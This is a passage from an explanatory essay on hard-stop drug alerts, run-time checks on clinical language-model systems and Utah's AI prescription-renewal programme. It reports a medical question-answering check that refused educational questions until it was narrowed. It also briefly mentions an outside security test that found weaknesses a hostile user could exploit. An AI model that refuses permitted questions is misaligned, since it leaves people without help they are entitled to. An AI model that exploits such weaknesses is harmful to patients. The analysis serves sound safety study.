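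The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes:

| | Block | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. That is a very large effect for an alert, but ten minutes is a short time to watch for reorders. In Seoul, Park and colleagues counted an alert as overridden if the doctor placed the order again within 48 hours, and found an override rate of 92.9%. An earlier study of the same department used only the computer log and found 61.9%. The two Seoul studies also sampled different alerts, so reorders don't explain the whole gap, but some of the 111 desired responses in Philadelphia may have been orders that clinicians placed again later.

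The measure also doesn't distinguish prevented errors from missed treatments. If a patient needed both drugs and the doctor gave up on ordering one, that counted as a desired response.

The rule forbids a combination, so the software blocks whichever drug the doctor orders second, even if that drug matters more to the patient. Of the 211 orders that clinicians placed again, 199 were for warfarin alone, so most of the blocked orders were probably for warfarin too. For a patient already taking the antibiotic, the block protected against bleeding by withholding the drug that prevents clots, even if changing the antibiotic would have been safer.

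### The four delays

Two patients got the antibiotic late and two got warfarin late. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought the clinicians had probably been distracted while prescribing and had not followed through with the call to the pharmacist.

Accounts differ on whether anyone was harmed. Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients was harmed. The trial's registry entry, *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, gives "four adverse events" as the reason for stopping, and HealthExec quotes Strom as saying that the block "later caused harm". Perhaps a dangerous delay counts as harm in the registry entry and Strom's statement, while Penn Medicine means that nobody suffered a lasting injury. David Bates of Brigham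 and Women's Hospital, who wrote an editorial on the trial, was especially concerned about the late antibiotics and thought that those patients faced more risk from the wait than from the interaction.

The university's ethics board at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It later allowed the trial on condition that someone watch for harm and stop the trial if patients were being hurt. This monitoring revealed the delays in the group with the block. A hospital that installed the same block without monitoring might have seen only the improvement from 13.5% to 57.2%.

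Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from roughly 0.6% to 5%. The published accounts mention no such delays in the control group. But the block group had 194 of the 342 alerts, so even if the block had nothing to do with the delays, all four would have occurred in that group about 10% of the time. The main evidence that the block caused the delays is Strom's account of how they happened.

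The block's benefit is harder to estimate. Compared with the pharmacist's call, it prevented about 85 more combinations:

(0.572 − 0.135) × 194 ≈ 85

The block caused one dangerous delay for every 21 combinations it prevented. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled. Suppose taking both drugs in hospital causes one extra serious bleed per 100 patients, which is only a guess. The block would then have prevented 0.85 serious bleeds on average. The extra risk would have to be nearly 5 in 100 for the block to prevent as many serious bleeds as it caused delays.

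The trial cannot supply the real figure. Its main outcome was what clinicians ordered, and with about one bleed at stake, even a careful count of bleeds would have been inconclusive. The trial ran for six of its planned seven months, so finishing it wouldn't have helped much. The Ontario study gives a relative risk for people on long-term warfarin, but it may not apply in hospital, where staff can test a patient's clotting every day and may catch a problem before it causes a bleed. Delays and bleeds also can't be counted as equivalent, because the harm from a delay varies. Three days without treatment for pneumonia could be fatal, while a short delay in starting warfarin may do little harm if the patient is getting another anticoagulant.

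### Asking for a response without blocking

Strom's group also tested a milder alert for prescriptions that combine warfarin with anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. The combination nearly doubles the risk of bleeding in the digestive tract, according to *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions*. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010), Strom, Schinnar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to either a commercial alert that needed no response or a custom one they had to answer before continuing.

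The custom alert made no measurable difference. Clinicians left out the drug after 114 of 464 custom alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 commercial ones (28%). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of inappropriate ordering was 0.69 to 2.16, so the custom alert could have had a moderate benefit or doubled the odds.

The two trials involved different drugs and different control groups, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the effort needed to get past each warning probably explains much of the contrast. A clinician can answer an alert in a second, whereas Penn Medicine describes the way past the block as "deliberately inconvenient". This inconvenience made the block effective, but it also seems to have caused the delays.

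A recent study from China shows a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai:

| Level of alert | What the doctor has to do | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
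| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Change the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Change the prescription | 96.9% |

The hospital chose the level according to the kind of error, so the level alone may not explain the differences. Warnings did far better here than the custom alert in Philadelphia, perhaps because many were for simple mistakes. Over a third of the stopped prescriptions were for one nasal spray, mostly at an adult dose for a child, which a doctor can correct without giving up the treatment. The study didn't measure whether patients did better.

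### Ways past a block

Unlike the old cephalosporin warning, which rested on a false belief about the danger, the Philadelphia rule was right that combining the two drugs is dangerous. It was still wrong as an absolute rule because it made no exception for patients who needed both. The software fully satisfied the property "no patient gets both drugs" even while the four patients waited.

A hospital can add a way past the block, but this changes what anyone can prove about it. Let W mean that the patient is getting warfarin and T that the patient is getting the antibiotic:

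| Design | What the software can guarantee | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| No way past | ¬(W ∧ T) | Finding another treatment |
| Documented exception | W ∧ T → Exception recorded | Whether the recorded reason is true |
| Pharmacist release | W ∧ T → Released by a pharmacist | Whether the pharmacist answers in time and decides well |
| Emergency override with review | W ∧ T → Reason recorded and case sent for review | Whether the override was justified and anyone reviews it |

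These guarantees assume that every order for either drug goes through the software.

**Documented exceptions** are fast, but someone has to anticipate them. The Philadelphia block had an exception for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, but a doctor treating the disease apparently had to phone, even though treatment is more urgent. Clinicians can also enter a false reason to get past the block. In Riyadh, where doctors could type their own reasons for overriding an alert, 68% of the entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

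An exception is safer if it depends on facts already in the record. Masud and colleagues suggest suppressing an allergy alert if the patient has tolerated the drug before. This requires no typing, but the record must reliably show that the patient took the drug and had no reaction. For warfarin, the software could check for a recent clotting test and a lower dose. Developers could then prove that nobody gets both drugs without those precautions, which is closer to what doctors want than a ban.

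**Pharmacist release** brings in someone who can judge the individual case. The weakness in Philadelphia was that the clinician had to remember to call. The software could instead send the blocked order straight to a pharmacist, and the hospital could add a requirement about time:

□ (Blocked → decision within 1 hour)

Software can't make a pharmacist decide, so the designers must choose what happens if the hour passes without a decision. If the order stays blocked, the guarantee holds, but a patient may again wait for days. If the order goes through, nobody waits more than an hour, but the software can guarantee only that a pharmacist had a chance to object.

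The Shanghai hospital let an order through if a pharmacist had not decided on it within 30 seconds, which happened with 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to pharmacists. Doctors could reject a pharmacist's objection by giving a reason. They rejected 60 of 220 objections, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead. This arrangement reduces delays in a busy clinic, but the hospital cannot claim that a pharmacist approved every exception.

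An emergency override gives the best protection against delay, because the clinician can go ahead immediately and someone reviews the decision afterwards. But a review the next morning can't stop a drug the patient took overnight, so it mainly deters careless overrides and shows the hospital where its rule is wrong. Overrides can become routine if the software accepts any reason. In Shanghai, 97% of the flagged prescriptions with a documented reason went ahead.

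For this pair of drugs, I expect a block to work best if it automatically sends the order to a pharmacist and allows an immediate override in emergencies, but no trial here has tested that combination. When a block applies to a language model's output, the design also has to specify who receives the case, because there may be no prescriber at the screen to notice that the patient has gone without treatment.

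### When to use a hard stop

Strom told Reuters Health, in comments that International Business Times published, that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly. One suitable case is a prescription of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant patient. Acne treatment can wait, so wrongly blocking the prescription does little damage, while failing to block it could harm a child for life. With warfarin and the antibiotic, wrongly blocking the combination and failing to block it can both be serious.

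Clinicians accept some interruptions. Those Khan and Schnipper interviewed accepted that an alert about a serious risk might demand a response, and one said the best alerts bring up the corrected order, ready to sign. A review of hard-stop studies, reported by TechTarget, found two in which users accepted the design well, and one of these attributed the acceptance to how rarely the stops appeared. The reviewers warned that hard stops need user testing and a careful assessment of possible harm.

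Such assessments are still uncommon. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review of 33 articles by AHRQ, the US health research agency, found moderate evidence that medication alerts reduce errors and weaker evidence that they prevent injuries. Most studies measured either benefits or harms, in different settings, so the net effect was hard to estimate.

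The Philadelphia hospitals abandoned the block and went back to having a pharmacist call. Penn Medicine reported at the time that about 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

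## Language-model systems that apply clinical rules at run time

Engineers can prove a property of a fixed rule set once, before anyone uses it. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so a hard constraint on it has to be applied while it runs. The system can apply the rule before the model answers, by selecting the model's input, or afterwards, by checking its output.

Four language-model designs published in 2026 apply clinical rules at run time. One uses logic to select guidelines and passes them to the model. Another sends unsafe acupuncture prescriptions back for correction. A third tests whether the conclusions of a radiology report follow from its findings, and the fourth limits the dose a model proposes for an insulin pump.

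### Guidelines selected by logic

VerClin, a system by Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, applies its rules before the model answers:

1. In advance, a language model turns each guideline into triggers (findings that make the guideline relevant), exclusions and a priority. Triggers can be strong, moderate or weak.
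2. When a patient's message arrives, a model breaks it into separate facts and attaches the words that support each one.
3. An ordinary program gives every condition one of four truth values and works out which guidelines match.
4. If an unknown condition could change the result, a model judges it from the text of the case and the program recalculates.
5. Several copies of a model, each assigned a medical specialty, review the matches. A guideline goes through if at least one of them accepts it.
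6. GPT-5.2 receives the original wording of the accepted guidelines, with the most important first, and writes the answer.

The instructions tell GPT-5.2 to include the accepted guidance, but nothing checks that it does. If a guideline rules out a drug and the model recommends it anyway, the patient sees the recommendation. VerClin's exclusions are therefore hard constraints on which guidelines reach the model, but only advice about what it writes. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that every statement in an answer follows from a proof.

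They tested VerClin on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, and on two other benchmarks. The main comparison was with GPT-5.2 using ordinary text search, which gave it the five most relevant passages from the same guidelines:

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | Part of LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40.35 | 46.92 | 85.31 |
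| GPT-5.2 with text search | 45.71 | 69.89 | 90.52 |
| VerClin | 50.44 | 74.38 | 90.52 |

VerClin led by 4.73 points on HealthBench Hard, but it may do worse on questions it wasn't tuned for. The researchers studied the system's failures on the benchmarks, wrote corrections to its rules, and froze the corrections before the final scoring. They say the results measure "fitted benchmark performance rather than zero-shot generalization".

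In the VerClin paper's own experiment, removing the fitted corrections lowered the system's score on HealthBench Professional from 74.20 to 69.45, slightly below the 69.89 for text search, so the corrections account for its whole lead on that benchmark. The guidelines also came from benchmark material, which probably helps explain why text search alone did so well.

### Four truth values

Suppose a guideline recommends amoxicillin for a streptococcal throat infection and has penicillin allergy as an exclusion. The patient clearly has the infection. VerClin's treatment of the guideline then depends on what the case contains about allergy:

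| Value of "penicillin allergy" | What the case contains | What happens to the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | "I'm allergic to penicillin" | Rejected |
| Contradicted | "I have no allergies" | Goes ahead |
| Both | One form lists the allergy and another denies it | Left unresolved |
| Unknown | Nothing | Goes ahead |

A patient who hasn't mentioned an allergy may still have one, so a system must not treat "unknown" as "no allergy". In a system that treats missing facts as false, like the one Gupta and colleagues used for cancer guidelines, a rule for patients with a throat infection and no allergy would recommend amoxicillin to a patient who was never asked about allergies. With four truth values, the negation of unknown is still unknown. An "and" condition is entailed only if every part is, so "throat infection and not allergic" is also unknown, and the rule doesn't fire.

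VerClin gives up some of this protection because an unknown exclusion doesn't cancel a proved trigger, so the last row of the table has the same outcome as the second. The result also depends on how the rule is written. If "not allergic" is part of the trigger, a missing allergy history holds the guideline back, but if "allergic" is an exclusion, it doesn't. VerClin probably lets guidelines with unknown exclusions through because patients don't mention most of the conditions that could exclude a treatment, and holding back all of these guidelines might leave the model with very few. GPT-5.2 sees the guideline's original wording and may ask about allergies, but it doesn't have to.

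A safer approach is to tell someone that the fact is missing. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to do this for hospital pharmacists. If the right dose depends on kidney function and the record has no kidney test, the system reports an "information gap" instead of a verdict.

The researchers tested the new system on the records and prescriptions of real inpatients in 500 checks, 37 of which should have found a problem. It found 26 of the problems and raised 9 false alarms, as calculated from the paper's percentages. The hospital's older rule-based software found 25 and raised 23 false alarms. The older software missed every problem involving special populations, such as frail patients or those with kidney disease, which the researchers attribute to facts that appear only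 in free-text notes. However, the pharmacist who compiled the list of 37 problems used the new system's knowledge base, which gives that system an advantage.

### Five attempts, then silence

*CORE-Acu* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends acupuncture points and checks each prescription after the language model has written it. It encodes more than 1,200 prohibitions, including pairs of points that practitioners must not combine and points they must not use in certain patients, such as Hegu, on the hand, in pregnancy.

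1. The system extracts the patient's conditions, such as pregnancy, from the text of the request.
2. The model writes a prescription in a fixed format.
3. A program lists the points and looks for forbidden pairs.
4. If it finds none, it releases the prescription.
5. Otherwise, it tells the model which rule the prescription broke and asks for a revision that leaves the other points unchanged.
6. After five failed attempts, it withholds the prescription and asks for human confirmation.

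Let C be the patient's conditions, A the prescribed points and F the set of forbidden pairs. The program releases a prescription only if:

(C × A) ∩ F = ∅ and (A × A) ∩ F = ∅

The first part means that no condition forms a forbidden pair with a prescribed point, and the second that no two prescribed points do.

On 1,000 test cases, the original model broke a rule in 30.0% of prescriptions. Training on acupuncture cases reduced this to 4.0%, and the check reduced it to zero. GPT-4o without the check broke a rule in 8.5%.

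The count of zero violations is less impressive than it looks, because the program that blocks violations also counts them. If the model had failed all five times, the system would have withheld the prescription, and the count would still have been zero. The paper gives a confidence interval of 0 to 0.37%, but this method of counting could not have found a violation in any number of test cases. The model's repair of all 40 prescriptions that broke a rule is more informative. It also means that the test never reached the last step, so the test provides no evidence about what happens when a person has to take over.

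A repaired prescription passes if the forbidden pairs are gone and at least one point remains, so it may not be a good prescription. The researchers don't report separately on the quality of the 40 repairs. The program also enforces the pregnancy rule whether or not needling Hegu during pregnancy is dangerous. In the paper's sample error message, the points SJ5 and GB41 are incompatible, but the sample prescription for migraine uses them together as main points. The message may be only a placeholder, but if it were a real rule, the program would reject the paper's own example.

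A check can also fire too often. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a company's medical question-answering system with a small table of dangerous combinations of drugs and patient conditions, such as the diarrhoea drug loperamide in someone with a fever. When the system finds one, it refuses or adds a warning. When the developers applied this check to every kind of request, the system started refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug, and its benchmark score fell by 13.8 points. That figure is rough because the test had only 50 cases. The developers then limited the check to outputs that tell someone what to take, such as translated prescriptions and discharge instructions.

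### Checking a radiology report against itself

A radiology report has a findings section, which describes what is visible in the image, and an impression, which gives the diagnoses. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, use Z3 to test whether the second follows from the first:

1. A model that can read images looks at a chest X-ray and writes both sections.
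2. A second model turns the findings into yes-or-no facts. Anything the findings don't mention counts as absent.
3. A program picks out the diagnoses in the impression.
4. For each diagnosis d, Z3 searches for a case that satisfies:

Findings ∧ Medical rules ∧ ¬d

The system keeps a diagnosis if the findings logically entail it and removes it if the Z3 solver finds a case in which the findings are true but the diagnosis is false.

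For example, let B stand for a blunted costophrenic angle (the normally sharp corner at the base of the lung looks rounded), E for fluid around the lung and P for pneumonia. Suppose the only rule is B → E, and the findings mention only B. The search for fluid is:

B ∧ (B → E) ∧ ¬E

No patient can satisfy this formula, so the system keeps the diagnosis of fluid. For pneumonia, the formula ends in ¬P instead. A patient with fluid and no pneumonia satisfies it, so the system deletes "pneumonia".

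The researchers applied this filter to reports from seven models on two sets of X-rays with known diagnoses. Precision, the share of stated diagnoses that were correct, rose by between 0.2 and 17.8 percentage points. Recall, the share of true diagnoses that the report included, fell by between 1.0 and 9.2 points. Whether the gain in precision justifies the loss of recall depends on the model. For MedGemma-27B on one set, precision rose by 17.8 points and recall fell by 3.3. For Lingshu-7B on the other, precision rose by only 0.3 points and recall fell by 9.2.

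The paper also reports "soundness", which it defines as the share of diagnoses that the findings support. By that definition, soundness should be 100% after filtering, but the table gives between 93% and 98%, so the researchers must have measured something else under the same name on these two sets.

Z3 tests only whether the report is internally consistent. If the image model misses the blunted angle and writes that the lungs are clear, both sections are consistent and the check passes. Singh and colleagues rely on the radiologist to confirm the findings. They also had experts compare 100 translated findings with the original text. The experts found no errors, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

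### A limit on insulin

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin. Too little insulin leaves their blood glucose high, and too much can lower it enough to kill them. An artificial pancreas measures glucose with a sensor and adjusts an insulin pump automatically.

Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, has a language model propose the doses. The model reads recent glucose readings, their trend and the amount of active insulin, meaning insulin from earlier doses that is still working. It then writes a dose and an explanation. It can't operate the pump directly, because a separate program reads the dose and applies two rules:

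- If the dose would take active insulin above the patient's limit, the program reduces it to fit.
- If glucose is near the low range (for example, below 100 mg/dL) and falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, the program cancels the extra dose.

Sarkar gives no figure for the limit, so suppose it is 4 units. The patient has 2.5 units active, and the model proposes another 3. The program gives:

min(3, 4 − 2.5) = 1.5 units

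Even if the model proposed 300 units, the pump would deliver 1.5. A solver could prove that no delivered dose takes active insulin above 4 units, whatever the model writes. This guarantee is much stronger than VerClin's and doesn't depend on a model's reading of free text.

The tests used a simulator with 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents. "In range" means a glucose of 70 to 180 mg/dL, and a failure is a glucose below 40 or above 600:

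| Controller | Adults in range | Adult failures | Adolescents in range | Adolescent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional dosing, told about meals | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0.00% |
| Controller the model learned from | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Language model (LLaMA 3.1 8B) | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |

The language model failed less often than the controller it learned from. Sarkar suggests that turning doses into words smoothed out extreme decisions. But the safety program could explain the improvement equally well, and the paper reports no run without it. Conventional dosing failed far less often than either, although it was given meal information in advance.

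More than 1% of the results were failures, although the abstract refers to "strict formal safety verification". Glucose can reach dangerous levels even when both rules hold every time.

### Why a dose limit does not keep glucose safe

Suppose each unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL over the next few hours. The patient is at 195 mg/dL with the full 4 units active. If no food is still being absorbed, glucose is heading for:

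195 − 4 × 40 = 35 mg/dL

That would count as a failure in Sarkar's test. If a recent meal will still add 100 mg/dL, the patient ends up at a healthy 135. Both cases satisfy the limit because it refers only to insulin, while the outcome also depends on food, exercise and how strongly the patient responds.

The second rule may act too late. A patient whose glucose is at 100 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute would reach 40 in half an hour, and cancelling the next dose doesn't remove insulin already under the skin. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) makes the same point about an artificial pancreas, whose controller can't take back an excessive dose and can at most turn off the pump.

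Proving that glucose stays safe therefore requires a model of how the body responds over time. If G is glucose and a prime marks the next moment, the model has the form:

G′ = f(G, active insulin, food, …)

The proof has to show that glucose always stays in the safe range for every patient and meal the model allows. *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018) describes insulin delivery this way, treating the patient's body and the pump as one system.

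*Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017) attempts such an analysis for a common type of feedback controller. A program uses a mathematical model of the body to search for controller settings that make glucose unlikely to leave a range of 4 to 16 mmol/L (about 72 to 288 mg/dL). The upper limit is high because glucose rises after meals and low glucose is the more urgent danger. The program also calculates the largest meal the controller can safely handle. The analysis covers a single meal, and it can't guarantee anything for a patient who eats more than the calculated limit or whose body doesn't behave like the model.

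Other researchers have used predictions in a shield, a program that overrides a controller's unsafe actions. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two shields on simulated patients. The first blocked insulin according to fixed thresholds. It reduced one controller's low-glucose events from 12.43% to 1.83%, but it raised another's high-glucose events from 1.99% to 14.17% and cut that controller's time in range from 78.72% to 73.15%. The second shield used a learned model of the body to forecast glucose. It did better, with time in range reaching 86.92%. These results are good evidence for the approach but not a proof, because a forecast can be wrong.

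The same goes for the results in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. A deliberately under-trained controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 simulated runs, and in none after retraining, but a dangerous case could still exist outside those runs.

### The allergy that never reaches the checker

Three of the four systems have to turn free text into facts before a rule can test anything, and no proof covers that step:

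| System | Where the rule acts | Source of its facts | Effect of a missed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerClin | Before the answer | The patient's message | The exclusion is unknown and the guideline goes ahead |
| CORE-Acu | After the answer, with retries | The text of the request | The program finds no forbidden pair |
| Radiology verifier | After the report | The findings section | The finding counts as absent |
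| Insulin controller | Between the model and the pump | A glucose sensor and past doses | The program works from a wrong number |

A system that works like CORE-Acu but prescribes antibiotics might receive this message from a patient: "I've had a sore throat and a fever for three days. Augmentin made my lips swell last year." Augmentin is a brand of amoxicillin with clavulanate, so this patient may well be allergic to penicillin. The extraction step has to recognise the brand and record that swollen lips suggest an allergy, but it might return only "sore throat" and "fever".

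The model then recommends amoxicillin. The checker compares amoxicillin with the two facts it has, finds no forbidden pair and releases the prescription. It has worked perfectly, because all it can guarantee is:

Extracted(p, allergy) ∧ Penicillin(d) → ¬Recommend(p, d)

To protect the patient, another statement must also be true:

Allergic(p) → Extracted(p, allergy)

The amiodarone rule in Boston failed because of a similar gap between the drug and its code. A short program could have listed every code for the drug, but nobody can list every way a patient might describe an allergy.

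The checker is also most likely to fail when the model has made an error. Suppose the model ignores a stated allergy in 2% of its answers, and extraction misses the allergy in 5% of messages. If these errors were independent, both would occur in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of cases, or 1 in 1,000. But an unusual description could easily cause both, especially if the same model writes the answer and does the extraction. If extraction missed the allergy every time the model ignored it, both errors would occur in 20 of every 1,000 cases.

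One remedy is to require evidence that the patient is not allergic:

Penicillin(d) ∧ Recommend(p, d, t) → ConfirmedNoAllergy(p, t)

If the system missed the sentence about Augmentin, it would now ask the patient about allergies instead of prescribing penicillin. But it would also have to ask every other patient who might get penicillin and whose record doesn't show whether they are allergic to it. It could still fail if the extraction step wrongly recorded "no allergies", so a hospital should also compare the result with the coded allergy list.

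### What a prohibition leaves out

Even with better extraction, a list of prohibitions would not be enough, because software that recommends nothing violates none of them. The best recent evidence on how much this matters comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which created 1,000 variants of 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. At least three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions. Leaving out an action that the physicians considered appropriate counted as an error of omission, and recommending an inappropriate one counted as an error of commission. An error was classed as severe only if all the raters agreed that it was.

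The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. In the current version of the study, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which even a complete and perfectly enforced set of prohibitions would not have prevented.

The 80% may be somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor.

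The study also scored a hypothetical adviser that did nothing. It risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. So when a system like CORE-Acu stops without giving advice after a number of failed attempts, that is safe only if a person takes over.

*IatroBench* (2026) scored the two kinds of harm separately and found the same pattern. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models, while no model's commission harm was above 0.61. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 0.09 for commission and 1.13 for omission. These results call for some caution because Claude Opus did the scoring and also had the lowest omission harm.

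A model can also flag a problem correctly and still give the wrong output about it. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), Normand, Borsi and colleagues used a language model to check the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England for problems with their medicines. An experienced clinician judged that 206 of the patients had a problem that needed action, and the model flagged all of them. But its output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

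Even that figure overstates the model's performance, because 59 of the 130 patients had no problem and the model rightly left them alone. It both identified every issue and proposed the right response for only 71 of the 206 patients who needed action (34.5%). The clinician could also see the model's answers while judging them, which probably raised the scores. The model was an open one from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

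Normand and colleagues counted 178 separate failures. Only 25 were factual errors, such as a wrong threshold or a mistake about what a medicine contained. Rules and drug databases could prevent many of those. The other 153 came from misjudging the patient or the situation:

| Kind of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Acting with too much confidence on uncertain information | 51 |
| Applying a guideline that didn't suit the patient | 49 |
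| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 |

Hard constraints could help with some of these. The model advised one woman to stop her contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative, which would have left her unprotected. A rule about the order of events could forbid that:

□ (Stop contraceptive → Alternative in place or declined)

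In other cases, a naive rule would cause the error. One patient took ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet provides the intended dose of 3.75 mg. The model flagged this as a duplicate and advised stopping the smaller tablet. A simple ban on prescribing the same drug twice would produce the same error every time.

More rules of the form "always recommend" would reduce omissions, but they would have made things worse for an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty. She had stopped aspirin, a statin and two other kinds of heart medicine nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all four, as a guideline might for a younger patient. The clinician considered this inappropriate at her stage of life. A rule could make an exception for patients who have chosen comfort over longer treatment, but the model had only coded records, without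 the doctors' notes, and those records didn't include her goals of care.

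## Automated prescription renewal in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask a chatbot to renew a prescription that has run out. Doctronic, the company behind it, needed the state's permission because only licensed professionals may prescribe. A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waive rules temporarily so that companies can test AI under supervision.

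The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, both sides signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year, so the programme needed an extension to continue past late October 2026.

A renewal goes through these steps:

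1. An outside service confirms the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and image recognition software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a physician.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses, laboratory tests, allergies and symptoms.
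5. The system approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician.

For the first 250 patients, a physician has to approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

### How the limits are enforced

The agreement sets firm limits, but it rarely describes the software behind them. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), the company's page for patients, and the state's status page, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, add a few details:

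| Limit | Enforced by | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Only drugs on the permitted list | Unknown | Whether separate code compares each renewal with the list |
| No controlled substances | "Hard stops" | What the stops consist of |
| No new drugs or changed doses | A comparison with Surescripts | Whether code or the model makes the comparison |
| Questions about the patient's health | The chatbot | Whether anything checks that it asked them all |
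| Interactions, allergies and contraindications | A commercial drug database, First Data Bank | Whether the model can disregard a match |
| Referral of complex or conflicting cases | Unknown | The "predetermined safety thresholds" |
| Approval of each renewal in phase one | Physicians | Little |

None of these documents shows which limits depend on instructions to the model. Separate code probably enforces the permitted list, because Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a website that lists the patient's medicines and whether each can be refilled. If so, a developer could prove that no unlisted drug is ever renewed, as long as every renewal passes through that code. The referral of "complex" cases is the hardest limit to prove anything about, because nobody has published a definition of complexity.

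The state's status page also mentions an outside security test that found weaknesses a hostile user might exploit. The Office replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

### What is on the list

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from amlodipine for high blood pressure to vitamin E. Doctronic's own list, the *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, leaves out the lidocaine patch and so contains 191, though it gives the total as 190. Both lists exclude controlled substances, and the company also excludes injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics.

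Some entries don't fit the programme's own rules. Doctronic's entry for the hormone medroxyprogesterone includes the brand Depo-Provera, which is an injection. If the software checks only the ingredient, it could renew the injection, much as the hospital reminder described earlier wrongly counted a varenicline nasal spray as a stop-smoking treatment.

The list also includes the painkiller ketorolac under the brand name Toradol. Its American label limits treatment to five days, but the shortest renewal is 30 days. The list also has a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming, although the state promises on its page that the AI will not handle addictive substances. A program that only looks up a drug's name would approve unsuitable renewals of these drugs that a reviewing physician would probably stop.

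### Why renewal suits fixed rules

To prescribe a drug for the first time, a clinician has to make a diagnosis and choose a treatment and a dose. For a renewal, another clinician has already done this. The software only has to decide whether to continue the same prescription or refer the patient, so the main conditions are short:

Renew(p, d, t) → Listed(d) ∧ SamePrescription(p, d, t) ∧ ¬Warning(p, d, t)

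Warning is true if the interview or the drug database shows a reason for concern. When a condition fails, the patient sees a physician by video. This normally costs $39, though Axios reports that patients can get a free consultation if the system rejects their request. When Axios' reporter tried to renew a normally eligible drug, the system rejected the request and transferred the reporter to a video chat. The delay is only an inconvenience for most patients, but it can be dangerous for someone who has run out of a blood thinner.

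A first prescription involves much more than a renewal. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes a newer Utah programme in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to adults after a questionnaire and a face scan from five angles. The app has to determine whether the patient has acne and which treatment is suitable, and a list of permitted drugs isn't enough to establish either.

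Nolla's programme has stricter published targets than Doctronic's. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Doctronic's agreement lists similar measures but sets no numerical targets.

### What a permitted-drug list cannot catch

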